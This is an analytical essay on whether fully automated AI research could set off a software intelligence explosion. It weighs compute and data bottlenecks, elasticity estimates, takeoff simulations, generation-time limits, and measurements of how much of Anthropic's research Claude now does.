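An AI system that could do every task in AI research would still have to test its ideas. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model's design will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the results. Every comparison requires chips. If 2,000 researchers share 200,000 chips, each has 100 for experiments, but 20 million automated researchers sharing the same chips would have one for every 100 researchers, and they would also need chips to run on.

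Premise D of the automated-research argument is that limits on compute, data and time will not stop the feedback loop. Laboratories already spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data (training material generated by AI systems), basic research and unreleased models. The estimate relies on investor documents prepared before the year ended, and on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs across years.

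Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates from those figures that final runs took 22.6 per cent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. These are shares of R&D compute spending, and experiments probably get less computation per dollar than final runs because chips stand idle between experiments and while people fix failed ones. The figures show that laboratories find experiments worth paying for, but not whether better researchers could manage with fewer.

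### How far researchers can replace chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

*E* = (*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *E* is research effort, *K* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour (human or AI) and *a* is the weight of compute. *E*, *K* and *L* all start at 1, their present level. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. ρ is negative for complements, positive for substitutes and zero in the Cobb-Douglas case.

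Suppose ρ is −0.2, the two weights are equal and the stock of chips stays fixed. As the workforce expands, *L*^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, so the expression in brackets falls from 1 towards 0.5, and research effort rises towards 0.5^−5, or 32 times its starting level. If progress is proportional to effort, unlimited AI labour makes it at most 32 times as fast.

The table gives research effort for other values of ρ, calculated from the same formula with equal weights and fixed compute.

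| Size of workforce | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6 | 10 | 35 |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 | 15 | 100 | 3,200 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

Doubling the workforce has almost the same effect in every column, but the table's 10,000-fold increase, from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, multiplies research effort by 4 in one column and by 3,200 in another. Raising compute's weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 from 32 to about 8.

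A ceiling still allows a burst of rapid progress. Suppose research effort suddenly rises fifteenfold, software had been doubling every 4.5 months, and each doubling makes the next one twice as hard. The first four doublings then take about 9, 18, 36 and 73 days. Together they take four and a half months, compared with a year and a half at the old pace, and by the end progress has slowed to roughly that pace again. Progress could keep accelerating under a ceiling only if each discovery made the next one easier, and historical studies show no sign of that.

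The stock of chips is growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Once labour is abundant and compute is the limit, research effort grows in proportion to compute, so tripling the chips used for experiments would triple the maximum research effort. Progress could then be very fast, but it would not be a software intelligence explosion, because its pace would depend on chip factories and power stations.

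### Four laboratories and two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. It used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method assumes that a company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and chips that gets the research done. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will use much more compute per employee, while one that needs them in fixed proportions will not change the mix. In symbols:

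ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

With raw compute as the input, they estimate a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee. This estimate corresponds to the last column of the table above, where fixed compute sets no limit.

Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest training run. If a laboratory's largest run takes 100 units of compute and it has 300 units for research, it can run three full-size experiments. If both numbers grow tenfold, it can still run only three. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add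 nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

The two versions support opposite conclusions about the same decade. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used much more of it per employee, as they would if chips could replace people. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if people could not replace experiments. The size of past training runs therefore matters even though a software intelligence explosion would take place on a fixed stock of chips. The evidence points to a compute bottleneck if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, and against one if small experiments remain informative.

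Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They say the first has relatively better data. But they also note that adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

That test is weaker than it seems because of how they measured research compute. They had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore uses training compute to explain a quantity they had calculated from it. That version also assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so only changes in headcount can inform the estimate. They acknowledge this assumption and warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

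The assumption also makes the result hard to believe. If laboratories ran the same small number of experiments every year, and extra people were useless without more experiments, the companies would have wasted most of the money they spent on extra staff. More likely, the number of useful experiments grew, or extra researchers made better use of the experiments they had.

Epoch AI's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs, not a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would not by itself affect either estimate of σ, because it would change every observation by the same factor, but both estimates could change if the ratio rose or fell over the decade.

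The first estimate is also fragile. With data from 2020 onwards only, σ falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 is quite possible. A different method of calculating the price of compute lowers it to 0.89. The paper describes this result as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. That would still leave room for a large speed-up, since with equal weights a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at roughly 300 times the present speed.

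### Getting more from the same chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, Tom Davidson treats limited compute as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion and responds to it. One of his replies is that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a laboratory that has enough compute for three full-size experiments can run 3,000 small ones instead.

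Chan and colleagues agree that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and think that more research could improve the methods. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed reduction in the compute experiments need, however large, does not change the condition for an intelligence explosion. Today's pace of research already reflects any reduction that laboratories have achieved, even a thousandfold one. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn the same things from smaller and smaller experiments.

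Small experiments can also mislead, as Gundlach and colleagues' results for the Transformer suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and found that some improvements of this type help little, or even do harm, until researchers scale them up. An automated researcher restricted to small models might have discarded such improvements.

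Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If new software halves the compute needed to train a model of given ability, the same chips can train twice as many such models. This helps if researchers can learn how to build the next models from experiments on earlier ones, but not if they have to experiment near the frontier, because the laboratory will also use the better software in its largest run. That run still takes 100 units of compute and produces a more capable model, and 300 units of research compute are still enough for only three experiments of that size.

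The best-known case of progress with scarce chips is DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. Epoch AI notes that its final training run took only 2.788 million chip-hours, although export controls had limited the company's access to advanced chips. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, that would cost about $4 million to $8 million. This shows that a laboratory short of chips can train a strong model cheaply, but the figure excludes experiments, so it does not show that working out how to train one is also cheap.

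Davidson's third reply concerns the value of ρ. Economists' estimates of how easily labour and capital replace each other across whole economies often make the two complements, but he doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from ordinary businesses and fairly small changes in the mix of inputs, and the table shows that such changes reveal little about a 10,000-fold one. In AI research, the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which is difficult to reconcile with a strongly negative ρ. The argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, because the growth of training runs cancelled out much of the growth in research compute.

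Researchers at Epoch AI have a counter-argument that applies even if compute and labour are not complements. In the Cobb-Douglas case there is no ceiling, but increasing labour alone is less effective than increasing both inputs. The condition for acceleration after full automation, which was that *r* exceeds 1, becomes:

(1 − *a*) × *r* > 1

If companies buy inputs efficiently, the weight *a* equals compute's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, *r* has to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, between 1.2 and 1.9, would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6 when multiplied by the one-third share for salaries.

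This objection is stronger than the ceiling of 32 because it does not require compute and labour to be complements. It does require that they not be substitutes, since Whitfill and Wu show that the factor (1 − *a*) disappears from the condition once σ is above 1. A σ of exactly 1 is a convenient assumption that nobody has verified for AI research. But anyone who uses the historical estimates of *r* to predict an explosion has to assume that σ is above 1, or that AI researchers are worth much more than their number suggests.

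### Data

A larger automated workforce does not necessarily produce more training data. Language models first learned from internet text and human demonstrations. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI already does better than they do.

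In mathematics and programming, laboratories have found a way around part of this problem. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks each attempt by running the program or verifying the answer, and the model learns from the successful attempts. The supply of data then depends mostly on how much computing power the laboratory can spare. Much of AI research suits this method too, since an AI can quickly test its own changes on a small model. Testing whether a change also helps a very large model takes more computing power, so compute again limits how much of this data a laboratory can produce.

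Biology is different because its measurements are slow. Suppose a program's tests take one minute and an experiment on living cells takes two weeks. In a year, one computer can return about 500,000 results, while one laboratory bench can return 26. More benches would give more results, but if each experiment depends on the outcome of the last, there can still be only 26 rounds a year. A better scientist, human or AI, could choose more informative experiments and make better use of old results, but could not make the cells grow much faster. Scarce data is therefore a greater threat to premise F, that the gains will reach abilities outside AI research, than to the feedback loop itself.

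The loop may still depend on data more than the software estimates suggest. Cunningham and colleagues describe two views of past progress. According to an earlier study of language models, most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from each piece of data, in which case better algorithms would ease a data shortage. The researcher Beren Millidge instead claims that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". In his view, much of the gain came from filtering out poor text and from the costly data that laboratories use to train models after pretraining.

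If Millidge is right, the main question is how much of that work AI can take over. Filtering seems to bring a one-time gain, since a laboratory can remove the same bad text only once. The later material is easier to expand because much of it consists of automatically scored practice tasks, and AI systems could help design more of them. This would work best in fields where automatic checking already works. There are hardly any public figures on what laboratories spend on data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the past decade's progress came from that spending.

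### Evidence that would settle the question

The cleanest test of the compute limit would be an experiment inside a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, though they expect this to be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

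The survey would probably not help much, because the predicted answers to the question about researchers, in the first row of the table, range only from 1.37 to 1.47 times as much progress, and no manager could estimate progress that precisely. With a hundred times the labour, the predictions range from 3.3 to 35 times as much progress, a difference an experiment could detect. Only AI agents could supply that much labour at a reasonable price.

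Such an experiment would need some teams with extra chips and others with extra agents. If progress levelled off as agents were added, the cause might be a lack of chips or a lack of good ideas. If extra chips then restored progress, compute would have been the limit. The laboratory would also have to retest the best discoveries on much larger models, because a team with few chips might find only improvements that work at small scale.

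Disclosure could settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions more cheaply. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far compute holds back their research, along with the spending breakdown that would also help to estimate *r*. Yearly spending figures would replace the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, but would not show how small an experiment can be and still give the right answer. Laboratories could presumably find this in their own records, which should show how large a model they used to test each idea and whether the idea later worked at full size. They could publish the smallest reliable test size for each generation of models without describing the ideas. If that size has grown as fast as the largest training runs, a software intelligence explosion is much less likely. If it has hardly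 grown, the compute objection is much weaker.

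## How large the acceleration could be and whether it is a discontinuity

Progress could accelerate and still stop soon afterwards. Premise E of the automated-research argument is that the loop will run long enough to take AI far past human ability. Nobody can test this directly until a laboratory has automated all its research, so the evidence consists of models that extrapolate from the research people do now.

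### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the process in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a laboratory replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips doesn't grow after that, so all further progress comes from software.

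They measure results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both chips and software. Three such years separate GPT-2 from ChatGPT. They assume that software supplied half of recent progress, so software has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one year by itself.

Three inputs largely determine the outcome.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
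|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The range for the initial speed-up comes mostly from opinions. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Their average of 5 implies a speed-up of about 10 times for software alone. When researchers estimated the separate benefits, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the combined speed-up for software was 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

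The estimate of *r* starts from an empirical figure, Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden double it to 2.8 because better training produces more capable AI researchers, which they think are worth more than extra copies. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining, then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. They lower it again to 1.7 because researchers could no longer collect the easy gains that each new scale of hardware offers, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before full automation arrives. Some of these adjustments have evidence behind them, but their sizes are largely judgement. Removing either upward adjustment would bring the median below 1.

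The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, compared with 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Training could then become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, though they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold gain. They also estimate how far learning could surpass the brain, which sees little data for its size, spends much of its time on irrelevant material and sends signals slowly. They guess a factor for each shortcoming, multiply these together, and then lower the top of the range in case they have counted some gains twice.

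The total is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year. For comparison, the 22,000-fold gain in language-model training that Gundlach and colleagues examined, a little over four orders of magnitude, took eleven years.

The simulation draws the inputs at random from their ranges many times over. The table gives the share of runs that reach each result.

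| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden consider these figures reliable to one significant digit at most. They rule out thirty years of progress in one year unless a new paradigm appears or software can improve by about 30 orders of magnitude.

The 57 per cent would be much the same without feedback to accelerate progress after the first day. If software progress stayed at its initial speed, a sixfold speed-up would be enough to fit three years of progress into one, and on their range the chance of at least a sixfold speed-up is about 60 per cent. Feedback matters for the extreme results, such as ten years of progress in four months, which requires software to improve 60 times as fast as it does now. The initial speed-up is never more than 32, so every run that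 reaches that result must have accelerated.

With the median inputs, the acceleration is slight, and each doubling at first takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before. The simulation also lowers *r* steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, so an *r* that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress begins to slow.

Even a loop that slows down could satisfy premise E. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress, might give a laboratory a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. The gap in ability between each of them and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

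Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden name as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. That is only about one year's worth of progress, and would leave AI only somewhat better than the best researchers. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after full automation, for which there are no data. Several years' worth of further progress seems more likely, because the first automated researchers will probably learn much less efficiently than people do, but this gives little reason to prefer an estimate of six years' worth to one of sixteen.

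### Infinity and the length of a round

If *r* stays above 1 and software has no limit, the growth equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord calls this "singular growth". A simple example is d*A*/d*t* = *A*². If *A* starts at 1 and time is in years, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), which is 2 after six months, 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and infinite after one year.

Ord objects that the equation makes each improvement contribute to the next one immediately. Real improvements come in rounds, in which researchers design a system, train it and put it to work on its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If a round takes a year and each adds *A*² to *A*, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After one year *A* is 2, whereas in the continuous equation it is already infinite. With rounds, *A* eventually grows faster than any exponential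 but is finite on every date.

Growth can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the rounds' total length to stay finite. The size of the gain in each round matters much less. Adding 1 to *A* each time would be enough if the rounds shortened that quickly, but no finite gain per round would be enough if they stayed the same length.

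Ord illustrates the point with a toy model published in 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In the model, computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, these systems also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4 years, so infinitely many doublings occur by the end of the fourth year.

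Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip. The table compares computer speed in the two cases, as a multiple of the starting speed.

| Years from the start | No shortest round | No round under three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
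| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The two cases are identical for most of the four years. In the second, growth then stops accelerating. Each round still doubles speed, so speed grows sixteenfold a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, though eight times as fast as the original. Growth could keep accelerating only if later rounds brought larger gains than earlier ones.

Ord thinks there is probably a minimum length for a round. If so, progress might speed up while the rounds shorten, continue at a high but steady rate once they reach that minimum, and finally level off. He also gives reasons why it might level off early, including limits of neural networks, missing training data and weaknesses in the AI that started the process. An intelligence explosion could therefore end far below the limits of what intelligence can do, which is another reason to treat premise E as uncertain.

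His analysis also affects how people should interpret signs of acceleration. If a measure of capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, that pattern could continue forever without the measure reaching infinity. A measure could also reach infinity when a system's abilities have changed little. If a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but it has only reached 100 per cent accuracy on those tasks.

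Ord says that ruling out an infinite speed-up does not make the process safe. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### How short the rounds can get

The longest step in a round is usually the training run. If each run still took three months, a laboratory could complete only four a year. At the recent pace, effective compute grows about 1.8-fold in three months. To fit three years of progress into one year, each new model would need 5.6 times the effective compute of the last. To fit in ten years of progress, it would need about 316 times as much, which is roughly the difference in training compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Progress could therefore be very rapid even with long training runs, but it would come in large steps.

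A laboratory could instead use some of its software gains to shorten training runs. In one version of the simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that this takes one extra doubling of software, so a doubling of pace that would have needed five doublings of software now needs six. Three years of progress fit into one in 57 per cent of these simulation runs, compared with 56 per cent of the matching runs without retraining.

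In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow such an explosion. If the first training run takes 100 days, an explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other inputs are extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, those figures fall to about twice as long and more than seven months. Retraining would rule out a takeoff of days or weeks in most of these cases, but not one that takes about a year.

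Laboratories can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, through further training or better software around it. Chan and colleagues say this might avoid long training runs, but that it is unclear how far it can go. In the quickest loops, an AI could repeatedly redesign the software that gives it tools and instructions, taking only seconds each time. Ord thinks the gains would probably soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Redesigning pretraining can bring larger gains, but takes months.

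Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues against standard models in which enough researchers working in parallel can produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, and some of these steps must follow others.

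Trammell's alternative is that useful research effort equals either the research inputs available or the amount that current methods can divide up and coordinate, whichever is smaller. Software that lets many AI agents work as a team raises the second amount. What happens after full automation depends on how fast such methods improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result stands.
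- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they find. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. He also notes that AI could speed up research by becoming more intelligent, without adding researchers. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit on how many researchers can usefully work together rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see at what size extra agents stop helping.

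Limits on parallel work could greatly reduce the acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a version of the growth equation in which the rate of progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, because a growing workforce runs out of tasks it can do in parallel. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would then make progress only about 2.2 times as fast, compared with about 16 times as fast under the median value that Davidson and Houlden use for parallel work. If ideas got no harder to find and the workforce grew in proportion to *A*, then *A* would still grow faster than any exponential in the logarithmic version, but it would never reach infinity, even with no minimum generation time.

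### The speeds in *AI 2027*

These limits matter most for the forecast behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland based their speed-ups partly on surveys of AI researchers, not on an equation for returns, and had the speed rise gradually between milestones. In their median case, AI does 95 years of human research between November 2027 and April 2028. At most two complete three-month training runs would fit in that period, and possibly only one. Each would have to deliver decades of progress, unless runs became far shorter or most improvements needed no new run.

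Other forecasters have given slower estimates than Kokotajlo and Lifland, who expect AI to go from the best coder to the best AI researcher in 0.3 years. Four forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated 0.55 years and allowed for as long as 2.1 years. Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than the *AI 2027* median.

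The group has since become less confident. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model covers outcomes ranging from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until the laboratory gets more chips. The fastest cases depend on AI improving at choosing and interpreting experiments faster than useful experiments become harder to find. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26 per cent chance that AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43 per cent within three years. He raises these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. The group's earlier forecast had a median of about one year for nearly the same interval.

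A takeoff of about a year is a serious possibility on all of these estimates except that of the strongest sceptics, but the evidence doesn't make it the expected outcome. The modellers also chose many of the most important inputs by intuition, so their models agree partly because they have similar intuitions.

### A jump, a high speed or a change of pace

A fast takeoff can mean a jump in capability, a high but continuous speed of progress, or a sudden rise in the rate of progress. Of these, the models best support high speed. Davidson and Houlden's result still holds when they add retraining, and it would hold even if progress never accelerated after the initial boost.

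The main simulation also contains a sudden rise in the rate of progress, but only because it assumes that the laboratory gets its whole speed-up on the first day. In another version, the speed-up builds over five years as AI improves. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one is then 59 per cent, and the chance of fitting in ten years rises to 32 per cent, though this version also uses more generous values for *r* and for the distance to the limits. AI progress could therefore become very fast without a sudden change of pace. Whether the change is sudden depends on how abruptly AI takes over the last research tasks, which none of these simulations can predict.

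None of the models supports a break in the underlying trend. Davidson and Houlden assume smooth progress and leave out new paradigms, so their results are not evidence against a break either. But Ord's rounds show how continuous improvement in research could produce jumps between successive AI systems. If research makes ten years of progress in one year and a new AI model arrives every three months, each model is two and a half years ahead of the last at the old pace. That is far smaller than the century-long jumps in AI Impacts' historical sample. It could still be too large for methods in which a weaker AI supervises a slightly stronger one, and Ord warns that with larger steps between models, society would lose the chance to learn from the systems in between.

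## What has been measured inside AI laboratories

No laboratory has yet automated all of its research, so existing measurements cover AI doing part of the work. They are relevant to premise A of the automated-research argument, that AI will do all or nearly all AI research, and to whether AI already helps enough for progress to keep speeding up by itself.

### Code written by Claude

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80 per cent figure covers only production code. Company leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative, since Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and the remainder includes code generated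 by other programs.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If a fifth of those lines did not come from Claude, that fifth would be 1.6 times the engineer's total output in 2024, yet one employee reported having written no code for about five months. The line count is a poor guide to productivity, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

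Anthropic says human review of code has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. Claude now also reviews every proposed change, and the company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Other companies have published less. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it uses AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google as saying it does so in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees". Neither statement gives an amount. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues repeat. The figure has no starting point, so the share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 fails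 some of its research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader set of measures, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its computing power. The company measures the first on an Epoch AI scale from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most: at level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

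In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development (level 4). In roughly two-thirds of the work, Claude did large parts of the task but a person still directed it closely (level 3). More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Accounts of the starting point differ. Mint says Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* and Chan and colleagues give 1 per cent in March. Both can be true, and on either account the rise took about half a year.

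The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

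Having Claude rate Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness, but the choice of tasks may matter more. Records from July 2026 include work that people take on only because AI has greatly reduced the effort involved. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Claude's share of today's tasks can therefore be larger than its share of the work researchers used to do themselves, which is the share needed to apply Amdahl's law.

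The index can also exaggerate the speed of change, because each kind of task switches from "collaborates" to "leads" at a single threshold. Suppose Claude counts as leading a task when it can do 70 per cent of it unaided. If Claude went from 60 to 75 per cent on every task, the index would jump from zero to 100, although Claude's ability had risen by only a quarter. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the jump more gradual but doesn't remove the exaggeration.

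Even if Claude had taken over 26 per cent of the original work and did it instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, according to Amdahl's law. Help with the rest of the work would add to that. The index is good evidence that AI is taking over research tasks quickly, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like these.

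Premise A depends most on judgement, which Anthropic has tried to test directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn. It then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent.

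Beating people at moments selected for their mistakes is easier than beating them in general. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview would succeed about 42 per cent of the time on an even mix of the two kinds of moment. The improvement since November gives some support to premise A, but on this evidence researchers still choose better than Claude more often than not. Nobody has tested whether models can choose a year's research programme, which is harder than choosing the next step in a session.

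### Surveys and trials

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Technical workers gave lower figures when METR (2026) surveyed them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Value can rise less than speed if AI mainly speeds up less important tasks. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how unreliable such reports had been.

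In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that the developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about AI in 2026, but it still gives a strong reason not to rely on self-reports.

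METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Developers from the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Taking 18 per cent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, whereas working four times as fast would mean taking 75 per cent less time.

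The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect. Some developers refused to take part in METR's trials because they might be assigned to work without AI, so METR probably lost many of those who benefit most from it. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up by late 2025, but could not say by how much. The developers in the trials also lacked Mythos Preview and did not work on AI research. The trials make a fourfold gain at Anthropic harder to believe, but do not rule it out.

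Even if each researcher became four times as productive, AI progress would speed up by much less, because experiments still need chips and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the survey result, but also argues that Anthropic overestimates the productivity gain needed to double its overall pace of progress. Anthropic said that doubling it through AI assistance would require roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which Redwood takes to mean staff who work about 40 times as fast. Redwood thinks about 5 times as fast would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8 times.

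These three views can be compared by assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed. Staff who work four times as fast would then make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's view, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 times on Redwood's. Even if the survey answer is taken at face value, none of these views implies that progress would double.

### What agents can do alone

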